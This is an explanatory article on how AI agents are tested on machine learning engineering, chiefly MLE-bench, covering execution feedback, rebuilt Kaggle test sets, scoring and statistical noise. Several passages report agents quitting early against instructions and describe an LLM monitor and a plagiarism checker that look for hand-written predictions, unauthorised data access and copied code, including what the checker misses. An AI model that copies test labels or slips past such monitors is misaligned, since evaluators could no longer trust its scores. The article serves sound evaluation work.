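# Testing AI agents on machine learning engineering, and what they gain from running their code

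## What is being tested, and what counts as execution feedback?

Machine learning engineering is the work of building a program that learns from a dataset how to answer a question. For example, a hospital might want to know which of its brain scans show a tumour, or a retailer might want to use years of sales figures to predict next month's sales. The engineer inspects the data, chooses a kind of model, trains it, measures how well it predicts, and revises, usually many times. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, also count designing the measurement and dividing up a limited computing budget as part of the job.

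Several benchmarks now test AI agents on machine learning engineering. The agent gets a dataset, a written task and a time limit, and the benchmark scores the predictions it submits. Most of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning contests. The agent can run its own code while it works, and what it learns from doing so is called execution feedback.

AI laboratories care about this skill because their own staff use it to build AI systems. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proposes its set of 75 past Kaggle competitions as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all track how much of this work models can do alone. Those policies are motivated by possible recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system improves the process that builds its successors. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which presents a model trained for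 machine learning engineering, states recursive self-improvement as its goal.

### From a dataset to a tested model

Kaggle's best-known exercise for beginners is to predict which passengers survived the Titanic. The dataset is 93 kilobytes. Each row describes one passenger by age, sex, ticket class, fare and a few other facts. For 891 passengers, the row also includes a label, which records whether the person survived. The task is to predict the missing labels for another 418 passengers. The metric is accuracy, the share of correct predictions.

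An engineer starts by inspecting the data. About 38% of the labelled passengers survived, so a program that answers "died" every time is right for 62% of them, and a model with 65% accuracy has learned very little. Age is missing for 177 passengers, and some kinds of model cannot handle missing values. Inspection can also show that a metric is misleading. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which 91.5% of the cases fall in one class. Accuracy is a poor guide there, because a program that always predicts the common class scores 91.5%.

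The next part is the model, a formula with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs match the known labels as closely as possible. For a small table, common choices are logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small chains of yes-or-no questions.

A sufficiently flexible model can match all 891 labels by memorising the passengers, and then predict badly for new ones. This is called overfitting. To detect it, the engineer sets aside perhaps a fifth of the labelled rows as validation data and trains the model on the rest, which are the training data. The model's accuracy on the validation data is the validation score.

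The choice of which rows to set aside for validation can make the score misleading. Jin and colleagues describe a competition to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given community rule, where the test data include rules that never occur in the training data. With a random split, the validation rows would all concern familiar rules, and the score would be too high. The solution they show holds out one entire rule at a time, trains on the others, and averages the results.

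Even a well-made validation score becomes less reliable with repeated use, because someone who tries a hundred variants and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck on those particular rows. The final score therefore comes from a third portion, the test data, whose labels nobody building the model may have. This is the hidden test score. An agent with access to those labels could copy them into its submission or tune its program until the predictions agreed with them, and the score would then not measure how well the program handles new cases.

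### What a Kaggle competition supplies

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. By July 2026 Kaggle's public archive held about 18.7 million submissions and 11,930 competitions, only 460 of which counted towards medals, according to *Stranded Credentials* (2026).

A competition comes with a description of the problem, a labelled training file, test inputs without labels, a metric and a prescribed format for submissions. Contestants upload predictions, or in some competitions the code that makes them, and Kaggle scores the predictions against hidden labels. It divides the test rows into two parts, usually at random, as Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains. Scores on one part appear immediately on a public leaderboard, while scores on the other determine the final ranking, on a private leaderboard that Kaggle reveals only after the deadline.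 The top finishers receive bronze, silver and gold medals, with cut-offs that depend on how many teams took part.

The second, private leaderboard exists because contestants overfit to the first. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, give an example from the M5 Forecasting competition, where teams had to forecast 28 days of Walmart sales. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05, assuming that sales would rise in June as they had in earlier years. Sales did not rise in June 2016, and those teams fell far down the private leaderboard. This case is extreme; Bönisch and Losaria found that public and private scores differed by only 5–10% on average.

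Old competitions appeal to people building benchmarks because most of the parts already exist, including a long list of human results to compare an agent with.

### Agent, backbone and harness

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. Asked for a Titanic solution, it can write a plausible program but cannot run it to see whether it works. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this setup as its baseline and calls it "single-pass", meaning that the model gives one response, with no tools and no chance to revise.

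An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, here by writing, running and revising code. The language model inside it is called the backbone. The program around the backbone, which passes it prompts, runs its code and determines what happens next, is called the harness (older papers call it a scaffold). *BuggyMLE* (2026) describes a typical turn. The backbone writes its reasoning and a request in a fixed format, for instance to read the file main.py. The harness parses the request, carries it out inside a container and returns the output as part of the next prompt. The container is a sealed-off computing environment that holds the code and a read-only copy of the data. The episode ends when the agent declares itself done, sends a reply with no request in it, produces too many malformed replies or uses up its budget.

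Harnesses differ in how much they do for the backbone. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares two designs. In the first, called Chat, the harness supplies a summary of the data, the backbone replies with a complete script, and the harness runs it. If the script fails, the harness sends back a report and requests a corrected version. The second design is a coding agent, in which the backbone itself reads files, edits them and runs commands within one session. A coding agent can print ten rows of a table, or test a single suspicious line, before starting a long training run.

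A coding agent's session on the Titanic task might go like this. Its first program loads the table and tries to fit a logistic regression, but crashes with the message "could not convert string to float: 'male'" because the model accepts only numbers. The agent recodes sex as 0 or 1 and runs the program again. It crashes again, this time on the missing ages, so the agent fills the gaps with the median age. The third run finishes and prints a validation accuracy of 0.79. This is about the same as the accuracy of assuming that all women survived and all men died, a rule that needs no training and is right for 79% of the labelled passengers. The agent adds a column for family size, switches to gradient-boosted trees, and gets 0.83. It then retrains on all 891 rows and writes its predictions for the other 418 to a file.

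### What a run reveals

At the most basic level, a run tells an agent whether its program worked. The execution system behind *Frontis-MA1* distinguishes six outcomes: success, a crash, an empty program, a program that ends normally without writing a submission, a submission the scorer rejects, and a timeout. In two of these, the program finishes without an error but produces nothing that can be graded. For example, a Titanic submission with 417 rows instead of the required 418 would be rejected.

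After a crash, the error trace shows what failed and where. *Frontis-MA1* records a brain-scan classification job that stopped after 11.88 seconds. The trace pointed to line 151, where the program had passed an option called label_smoothing to a function that has no such option, so the repair is nearly mechanical. Other failures give much less information, such as when the machine kills a program for using too much memory. The Chat harness of Brilliantov and colleagues therefore adds a summary of hardware use to each failure report, and a note that distinguishes such kills from ordinary crashes.

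Running time is also feedback, because it determines how many more attempts fit into the time limit. Chan and colleagues found that the early agents they tested rarely mentioned how long a program would take, and that some cut their own runs short by overloading the machine's memory or disk.

Engineers can use training logs to see how the learning went and get an idea of what to change. A neural network passes over its data many times, and a program can print the error on the training and validation rows after each pass. If the training error keeps falling while the validation error rises, the model has begun to overfit, and the engineer can stop training sooner or use a smaller model. If neither error changes, the cause is more likely a bug or a badly chosen setting.

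The validation score is a single number that is useful for ranking solutions, but unlike an error trace, it gives no hint about what went wrong. An agent that sees 0.79 can't tell from the number alone why it isn't 0.85. The programming language produces the error trace, but the agent usually writes the code that computes the validation score, so a mistake in that code can produce a high score that is meaningless.

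Some benchmarks also report a leaderboard position. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of more than 200 competitions, including the Titanic task. After each full submission, the agent receives its score on the held-back test labels and the share of human competitors it beats. MLE-bench provides neither. Its checker only confirms that a file has the right format or reports what is wrong with it, so the agent has to judge quality from its own validation score. This makes MLE-bench stricter than Kaggle, where contestants can often make up to five submissions a day and see a public score for each. An agent in *MLE-Dojo* gets more information than those contestants, because the position it receives averages the public and private leaderboards.

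### How this differs from a unit test

Ordinary programming usually gets its feedback from unit tests, short pieces of code that check a function against a known right answer. For example, a sorting function given the list 3, 1, 2 should return 1, 2, 3. The check takes a fraction of a second and normally gives the same result every time. Jin and colleagues point out that a machine learning solution has "no test oracle", meaning that there is no right answer to compare the program with. Its quality is a metric on unseen data, which one can only estimate, and doing so requires running the training code.

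Running the code takes time and money. The Titanic model trains in seconds, but Zheng and colleagues report single runs of up to nine hours on MLE-bench tasks, and only two runs of that length fit within a 24-hour limit. Brilliantov and colleagues report that 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, costs between $24 and $85 depending on the provider, plus about $12 per run for the language model in one of their set-ups. Running all 75 MLE-bench tasks three times, for 24 hours each time, uses 5,400 processor-hours.

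The feedback is noisy as well. Suppose the agent in the Titanic session validated on 179 passengers, a fifth of the 891. If its model's true accuracy is 0.8, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{179}} \approx 0.03,$$

so a measured value anywhere between about 0.74 and 0.86 would be unremarkable. The improvement from 0.79 to 0.83 amounts to seven passengers. Comparing both models on the same 179 people removes some of the noise, though not all of it, and many models add more because their training involves random choices and comes out a little differently each time. Larger validation sets help, at the price of fewer rows to train on.

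Finally, no score shows that the work is done. A programmer can reasonably stop when all the tests pass, but an accuracy of 0.83 on the Titanic data might be close to the best anyone could achieve or well short of it, and the output doesn't show which. In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, agents in two of the three harnesses tended to quit early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving their scores for the full 24 hours. The third harness, AIDE, kept prompting the model for a better solution until it reached the time limit or a cap of 500 attempts. Brilliantov and colleagues do much the same with their simplest coding agent. Whenever it ends its turn before the deadline, the harness sends a short message with the time remaining and asks it to carry on.

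## How does MLE-bench turn Kaggle competitions into a test?

MLE-bench is the standard benchmark for machine learning engineering agents. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI published it on 10 October 2024. Each of its 75 tasks consists of a competition description copied from Kaggle's website, a dataset, a grading program and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. The agent reads the description, works on the data for up to 24 hours and produces a file of predictions. The grading program scores the file and determines whether the score would have earned a medal.

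### Choosing the competitions

Chan and colleagues started with the 5,673 completed competitions in Kaggle's public archive. They removed the community competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. At least two engineers checked every competition in the final set.

The team chose competitions where winning a medal required skills that matter in present-day machine learning, and where the description was complete enough to understand the task without the discussion forum. For practical reasons, the metric also had to be computable on a local machine, the answer had to fit in a simple table, and the licence had to allow reuse. The team avoided datasets that are popular outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, because language models are more likely to have seen them in training.

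MLE-bench also required the training and test data to come from the same distribution, so that a new test set could be cut from the training data. Applied strictly, this requirement rules out competitions like the one on Reddit comments, whose test data contains unfamiliar rules. MLE-bench therefore has few tasks in which the test data differs from the training data in this way, although such differences are common in practice.

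MLE-bench has 75 competitions for testing agents, plus seven more for developing them without tuning them to the test. The 75 cover 15 kinds of problem and originally offered a total of about $1.9 million in prizes.

The engineers also rated each competition's complexity by estimating how long an experienced colleague would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time to train models. They rated 22 competitions as low (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours). The estimates assume today's tools, so a competition that was hard in 2013 can count as low. They don't cover winning a medal, which can be much harder if the human competitors were strong.

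### Rebuilding the test set and the grader

Grading a submission offline requires the test labels, which Kaggle often keeps secret even after a competition ends. Chan and colleagues therefore made new test sets from the public training data. They normally set aside 10% of the training rows, hid their labels and left the rest for the agent. The same procedure would split the 891 labelled passengers in the Titanic competition, which is not one of the 75 in MLE-bench, into 802 for training and 89 for testing.

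Some datasets needed different treatment. A competition on New York taxi fares has 55 million training rides and only 9,914 test rides. Taking 10% of the training rides would have produced a test set of 5.5 million, so the team kept the test set at its original size. In a competition to predict H&M customers' purchases, the original test set covered the week after the training data ended, so the new one covers the last week of the training data. For a competition on the progression of a lung disease, the team set aside whole patients so that no patient appears in both sets. In a few cases, such as a competition on detecting insults in online comments, Kaggle had released the test labels, so the team didn't need a new split.

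Agents usually get somewhat less training data than the human contestants had. The loss matters most when the dataset is tiny. One competition on kidney tissue has eight labelled images. MLE-bench uses five for training and three for testing, so the score depends heavily on which images are in the test set.

Chan and colleagues also rewrote the grading programs, working from the metric in each competition's description. Many metrics are standard, but some are particular to one competition. In a chemistry competition, contestants predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms, and the pairs fall into $T$ types. The score is

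$$\frac{\log E_1+\log E_2+\dots+\log E_T}{T},$$

where $E_t$ is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true values for pairs of type $t$. Lower is better. Because of the logarithm, a 1% reduction in error is worth the same for every type. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the organisers set a floor of $10^{-9}$ on each type's average error, and a perfect submission scores about −20.7. A rebuilt grader has to reproduce details like this, or its scores will not line up with the human leaderboard.

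To check that the rebuilt competitions resemble the originals, the team confirmed that Kaggle's sample submissions, which show the required format, score similarly on the old and new test sets. The team also reports that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the leaderboard. The sample submissions are a weak check because they often contain the same value in every row, so their scores reveal little about how hard the new test rows are for a real model.

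*KompeteAI* (2025), which presents an agent for the same kind of task, makes a more direct comparison. Its developers ran several agents on the 22 low-complexity competitions and submitted the agents' predictions to Kaggle. All the comparable systems had higher medal rates on MLE-bench than on the real leaderboards, though each system ran only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agents also have newer tools than many of the original contestants had. Chan and colleagues themselves called comparisons with the human baselines "not apples-to-apples" in slides for a 2025 conference.

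### The set-up and the rules

In the standard set-up, the agent has 24 hours, one Nvidia A10 graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, 36 virtual processor cores and 440 GB of main memory. Because results vary a lot between runs, Chan and colleagues make at least three independent attempts (seeds) at every task and report the average. In one pass over all 75 tasks, OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the original experiments, used 127.5 million input tokens (word fragments) and 15 million output tokens.

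The agent can use the validation server to check the format of its submission file any number of times. The server returns no score, so the agent has to build its own validation.

Setting aside good validation data can be hard. In the Vesuvius competition, where the goal is to find ink in scans of ancient papyrus, Kaggle supplied three labelled fragments, and MLE-bench moves one to the test set. The agent can train on one of the remaining two and validate on the other, which halves its training data. It can also cut both fragments into pieces and hold some back for validation, but neighbouring pieces look alike, so the validation score may be too high.

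The rules require the predictions to come from a model separate from the agent. The agent is not allowed to fill in answers from its own knowledge, because it may have memorised them. In early experiments, the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of the Titanic data after seeing the first few. The rules also forbid agents from looking at other people's solutions, which are often available on Kaggle or GitHub.

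Chan and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o mini, to check the agent's logs and code for three kinds of violation: writing predictions by hand, calling an outside language model for help, and trying to reach data or code without authorisation. This tool raises many false alarms. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand, and human reviewers cleared all the flagged ones.

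A program called Dolos checks for plagiarism by comparing the submitted code with 50 leading public notebooks from the same competition. Dolos ignores variable and function names, so renaming them does not hide a copy. It breaks each file into overlapping runs of 23 code tokens and measures how many of the resulting fingerprints two files share. A similarity above 60% disqualifies the attempt and triggers a human review. Chan and colleagues found no plagiarism among the medal-winning submissions. Dolos would not catch an agent that remembers a winning strategy from its training and writes new code for it, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse is hard to detect.

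### The results of October 2024

The original experiments compared three harnesses with the same backbone, OpenAI's GPT-4o. AIDE, which the company Weco AI built specifically for Kaggle competitions, searches through many versions of a solution. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose harnesses in which the backbone calls tools to read and edit files and run commands. Chan and colleagues then tested AIDE, which did best, with other backbones.

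| Harness | Backbone | Valid submission | Above the human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

These models are now more than two years old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Both the harness and the underlying model greatly affected the scores. With GPT-4o, AIDE won about twice as many medals as OpenHands and about ten times as many as MLAB. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE nearly doubled its medal rate.

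AIDE and OpenHands produced valid files about equally often, so AIDE's advantage came from better solutions. AIDE was ahead on images, audio and other signals, but not on ordinary tables. On those, GPT-4o won medals in 20.0% of attempts with OpenHands and 18.8% with AIDE, a difference easily explained by chance.

Many attempts failed for reasons that have little to do with machine learning. With o1-preview, 98.4% of attempts produced a submission but only 82.8% produced a valid one, so about one attempt in six ended with a file the grader could not score. The validation server would have reported the problem without penalty, but according to the logs, agents did not always use it, even though their instructions encouraged them to.

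Agents in two of the harnesses, MLAB and OpenHands, tended to quit early. Chan and colleagues had expected this in MLAB and reworded the description of its tool for ending a run so that the agent would use it only after exhausting every way to improve, but this did not fix the problem. MLAB also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window, the amount of text a backbone can take in at once.

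With all three harnesses, agents also overloaded the memory or disk and failed to plan for running time. The 2024 scores therefore measure both how reliably an agent could operate a computer for a day and how much it knew about machine learning. Chan and colleagues warn in their slides that immature harnesses make it easy to underestimate a model.

### Smaller and repaired versions

The full benchmark has 3.3 terabytes of data and takes 1,800 processor-hours per seed. For teams without the resources to run it, Chan and colleagues recommend the 22 low-complexity tasks, known as MLE-bench Lite. Lite has 158 gigabytes of data and takes 528 processor-hours per seed if the agent gets the full 24 hours for each task.

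Lite has only 22 tasks, so each competition counts for 4.5 percentage points in a single pass. *MLExpert* (2026), which presents a model trained for machine learning engineering, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of Lite competitions (17 medals) in the paper's own harness and 72.7% (16 medals) in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

OpenAI has used a different subset. In the system card for GPT-5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI (2025) describes it as "30 of the most interesting and diverse competitions". OpenAI chose them from tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of data and a limit of ten hours, though the card does not explain what the hours refer to. It called this subset MLE-bench-30 in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex (2025) and still used it for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026). Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) also used it in *AIRA2*, a paper on a research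 agent from Meta. They preferred it to Lite because its 5 low, 20 medium and 5 high-complexity tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

The highest score in the GPT-5 card was 9%, by a model called ChatGPT agent. This is lower than the 16.9% that o1-preview had reached on the full benchmark ten months earlier, but it does not follow that the newer model was worse. In the original experiments, o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity tasks, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. On Lite alone, the same runs would count as 34.3%. If those rates held within MLE-bench-30, its expected score there would be

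$$\frac{5 \times 34.3 + 20 \times 8.8 + 5 \times 10.0}{30} \approx 13\%.$$

So the same agent would score 34%, 17% or 13%, depending on the set of tasks. The real score on the 30 tasks could be higher or lower, because OpenAI picked them by hand and they may not be typical of their complexity level.

Repairs to the tasks create further differences. Brilliantov and colleagues use the 30-task subset, with one task replaced for licensing reasons, and they corrected four tasks that MLE-bench's preparation scripts had broken. In the chemistry competition, the script had left out the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which Kaggle gave to all contestants and which agents need to predict well. In the other three, the agent's files contained information that revealed the test answers. The repairs leave the data split and the answers unchanged, so they should make the chemistry task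 easier and the other three harder. MLE-bench's maintainers know about these errors but have postponed the fixes to avoid invalidating earlier results. Brilliantov and colleagues report some experiments on 29 unrepaired tasks and others on the repaired set of 30.

Teams also change the standard hardware and time limit. Brilliantov and colleagues give their agent an A100 with 80 GB of memory, more than three times the A10's. Hambardzumyan and colleagues run theirs on eight H200 processors at once, each with 141 GB. *MLExpert* allows one H200 and 12 hours per task. Chan and colleagues ask developers to report such changes, along with the model, the harness and any internet access, because a medal rate is hard to interpret without this information.

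OpenAI has since revised the benchmark for its own use as MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 problems described in the GPT-5.6 system card (OpenAI, 2026). It keeps the most informative of the original tasks and replaces the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026, including an Arc Institute challenge on modelling cells. The agent can make up to three submissions and see how each scores on the test set, so it no longer depends entirely on its own validation. A percentile replaces the medal rate. To calculate it, OpenAI generates a range of strong solutions with a harness that uses extra computation, then ranks each model's solution, produced without that harness, against them. This percentile can't be converted into a medal rate from 2024.

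## How are agents scored, and what does each score hide?

The grading program first computes a raw score, the value of the competition's own metric on the hidden test labels. Raw scores are useful for tracking progress on one competition, but Chan and colleagues point out that they are hard to combine across competitions because each competition uses its own metric. Some metrics run from 0 to 1, others have no upper limit, and for some a lower value is better.

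A single raw score is hard to interpret without reference points. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives three for each competition it uses: the score for doing nothing, the score needed for a gold medal and the perfect score. In an image task, doing nothing means predicting the mean pixel value everywhere. AUC, a common metric, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For AUC, doing nothing means ranking the cases at random, which scores 0.5, while a perfect model scores 1. Even an AUC of 0.98 would fall just short of the human median in one competition discussed below.

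### Valid submissions, medians and medals

The simplest way to combine results across competitions is to report the share of attempts that meet a criterion. The valid-submission rate is the share of attempts that end with a file the grader can score. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) defines the above-median rate as the share that score strictly better than the median entry on the human leaderboard. The medal rate, MLE-bench's main score, is the share that would have earned at least a bronze medal.

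MLE-bench applies Kaggle's medal cut-offs to the private leaderboard of every competition, including those that awarded no medals on Kaggle.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

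Chan and colleagues say the cut-offs vary so that a medal reflects a similar level of achievement in every competition, but this is only roughly true. For example, the top 100 places earn at least bronze whether a competition has 250 teams or 999, which is the top 40% in the smaller competition and the top 10% in the larger one.

In a competition with 1,200 teams, gold goes to the first 12 places, silver to the next 48 and bronze to the 60 after that. The medal rate counts all medals equally, so an agent that would have placed 120th scores the same as the winner, while one that would have placed 121st scores the same as an agent that never produced a valid file.

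A breakdown by medal recovers some of this information. o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of attempts, with gold in 9.4%, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%, so more than half of its medals were gold. But papers define these categories differently. Chan and colleagues count an attempt as "bronze" only if bronze was its best medal, while *Synthetic Sandbox* counts every attempt that meets or beats the bronze threshold. By the second definition, o1-preview's bronze rate would be 16.9%.

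### Percentile rank

Percentile rank keeps the agent's position on the leaderboard. With $N$ entries and the agent at rank $R$, where 1 is the best, it is

$$P = \frac{N-R}{N-1}\times 100.$$

On the percentile scale, first place scores 100 and last place scores 0. Among 1,200 teams, rank 120 scores 90.08 and rank 121 scores 89.99, so an agent that falls from 120th to 121st loses its medal while its percentile drops by less than 0.1.

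Hambardzumyan and colleagues use percentile rank as their main metric for this reason, and because it registers progress on hard tasks. An agent that climbs from the 5th to the 55th percentile has improved a great deal, but its medal rate does not change. Their results also show that the choice of metric can determine which agent comes first. They compare AIRA2, their own agent, with CobraAgent on 30 MLE-bench tasks after 24 hours:

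| | AIRA2 | CobraAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentile rank | 81.5 | 72.7 |
| Any medal | 72.2% | 78.9% |
| Silver or gold | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| Gold | 41.1% | 16.7% |

CobraAgent won more medals, but about a third of them were bronze, compared with less than a tenth of AIRA2's. (AIRA2 also had eight graphics processors to CobraAgent's one, so this is not an even contest between the two designs.)

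An agent's percentile rank depends on who entered the competition. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile is also harder than moving from the 40th to the 45th, because it means overtaking much stronger contestants, but an average over tasks counts both as five points.

The leaderboard position that MLE-Dojo gives its agents is a close relative, called the HumanRank score. For an agent at position $p$ among $N$ submissions on a leaderboard, it is

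$$s = 1-\frac{p}{N}.$$

At rank 120 of 1,200, the HumanRank score is 0.900, almost the same as the percentile rank. The two differ more in small competitions, where the winner among 20 teams has a percentile rank of 100 but a HumanRank score of 0.95. Reporting the better of two runs on each task, as Qiang and colleagues do, is a bigger obstacle to comparison because it gives higher numbers than averaging over runs.

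### Crowded leaderboards

Medals and percentiles both depend on rank, and on some leaderboards large differences in rank correspond to tiny differences in quality. *MLZero* (2025), which presents an agent for the same kind of work, lists the thresholds for a competition on detecting toxic comments. The median AUC is 0.9808, and bronze starts at 0.9864, silver at 0.9867 and gold at 0.9874, so the bronze and gold thresholds are only 0.001 apart.

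Such a difference may not reflect skill. If a rebuilt test set happened to be just easy enough to improve scores by 0.001, a bronze-level solution in a competition like this would get gold.

The extreme case is a competition on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, where the median score is 0.9991 and all three medals require a perfect 1.0. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 150 teams share the perfect score, so a solution that scores 0.99996 lands at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal. With another 0.00004, it would tie for first place and gain a gold medal and about 12 percentile points, so switching from medals to percentiles only partly solves the problem.

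Crowding matters most for MLE-bench Lite. The benchmark's maintainers list three Lite competitions as crowded, including the toxic-comments competition, and Lite also contains the cactus competition. These four tasks make up 18 percentage points of the Lite medal rate.

### Tasks with no human leaderboard

Some benchmarks give the agent a working program and ask for a better one, so there are no human contestants to rank it against. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, measure how far the agent improves on the original program, relative to the full range of the metric:

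$$\hat p = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{agent}}-p_{\text{baseline}}}{|p_{\text{best}}-p_{\text{worst}}|}\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{agent}}$ and $p_{\text{baseline}}$ are the test scores of the agent's program and the original program, and $p_{\text{best}}$ and $p_{\text{worst}}$ are the metric's theoretical best and worst values. If the original program has an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent raises it to 0.85, the score is 0.05.

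This puts different metrics on a common scale, but it doesn't account for how much room there was to improve. An agent that starts from an accuracy of 0.95 can score at most 0.05, so tasks with weak starting programs can dominate the average. The formula also turns every negative result into zero, so an agent that makes the program worse gets the same score as one that leaves it alone.

Zou and colleagues also report a pairwise win rate, the share of comparisons with other agents in which an agent has the strictly better test score. The win rate doesn't depend on the metric's scale, but it does depend on which agents are compared, so adding a weak agent raises the win rates of the others.

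### Several attempts at the same task

The medal rate describes a single attempt. To describe what an agent can do with several, Chan and colleagues use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task wins a medal. If the agent has made $n$ attempts at the task and $c$ of them won medals, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every attempt failed. The benchmark's score is the average of this estimate over all tasks.

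Suppose an agent wins a medal in 4 of 16 attempts at a task. Then pass@1 is 4/16, or 25%. For six attempts,

$$\text{pass@}6 = 1-\frac{\binom{12}{6}}{\binom{16}{6}} = 1-\frac{924}{8008} \approx 88\%.$$

A simpler method is to take 25% as the true success rate and compute $1-0.75^6$, or 82%. This gives results that are too low on average, because the 25% is an estimate from 16 attempts.

The average over a benchmark rises much less than this, because the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never succeeds on many others. Take a benchmark of 20 tasks. The agent wins a medal in all 16 attempts at two tasks, in 4 of 16 attempts at four tasks, and in none of its attempts at the other 14. Its pass@1 is 15% and its pass@6 is 28%. However large $k$ becomes, the estimate cannot exceed 30%, the share of tasks with at least one success. (In the original experiments, o1-preview's medal rate roughly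 doubled between one attempt and six.)

An agent that fails every attempt at a task may still be able to do it. If its true chance of a medal were 3% per attempt, it would fail all 16 attempts about 61% of the time, and the formula would then estimate its chance of success as zero for every $k$.

### Which submission counts

Counting a task as solved when any of six attempts wins a medal assumes that someone can identify the winning attempt. The agent or its harness has to choose without seeing the test labels. An agent faces the same problem within a single run, because it may produce dozens of candidate submissions.

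Brilliantov and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing an agent's final submission. Self-selection picks the one with the best validation score, while oracle selection picks the one with the best hidden test score. The oracle result shows how good the agent's best work was, but oracle selection can't be used in practice because it requires the test answers. The difference between the two results is called the selection gap.

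A table can mislead readers if it doesn't say which selection method it uses. On 14 of the harder MLE-bench tasks, Brilliantov and colleagues compared a single coding agent with a group of three agents that worked in parallel and could message each other. With self-selection, the single agent won medals in 55.7% of attempts and the group in 33.3%. With oracle selection, the group's medal rate was 53.0%. A reader who compared that rate with the single agent's self-selected 55.7% would conclude that the two performed about equally well.

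### How much of a difference is chance

Results vary between seeds because the backbone's replies involve random choices, and an early difference in the code affects everything that follows.

If $n$ complete passes over the benchmark give scores with a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on a field with similarly noisy results, gives the usual 95% interval as

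$$\bar X \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar X$ is the average and $t$ is a multiplier that depends on the number of seeds. For large samples it is about 2. For three seeds it is 4.3, because three numbers are a poor basis for estimating a standard deviation.

Most MLE-bench results are averages over three seeds, with a "±" that shows one standard error. With so few seeds, that range contains the true value only about 58% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores, though it's easy to mistake for a 95% interval.

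Two agents in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' comparison show how little three seeds can settle. MARS+ has a medal rate of 64.4 ± 1.1% and FM-Agent 2.0 has 61.1 ± 2.9%. These figures match three passes over 30 tasks in which MARS+ won 20, 19 and 19 medals and FM-Agent 2.0 won 20, 18 and 17. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.1^2+2.9^2}\approx 3.1$$

percentage points. With three seeds per agent, the multiplier for a difference is at least 2.8, so the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +12 points. MARS+ may well be better, but the data are also compatible with FM-Agent 2.0 being better by several points.

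Standard errors in the same table can also measure different things. CobraAgent's medal rate is 78.9 ± 1.1% and AIRA2's is 72.2 ± 4.7%, but these errors don't show which agent is more consistent. CobraAgent's 1.1 matches the standard error across three complete passes, which earned 24, 24 and 23 medals. AIRA2's 4.7 matches the standard error from treating its 90 attempts as a single sample, which mixes in the difference between easy and hard tasks.

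Whether a score's uncertainty interval should include differences between tasks depends on the question. Brilliantov and colleagues hold the set of tasks fixed and use bootstrapping. For each task, a program draws at random from the agent's actual runs, with replacement, until it has as many as there were originally. It averages the runs within each task and then across tasks. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which shows how much the score might change if the same agent attempted the same tasks again.

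*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark for tuning the settings of machine learning models, resamples tasks instead of seeds. Its intervals show how much the score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Judging whether an agent would also do well on new competitions requires this kind of interval, which resampling seeds cannot provide.

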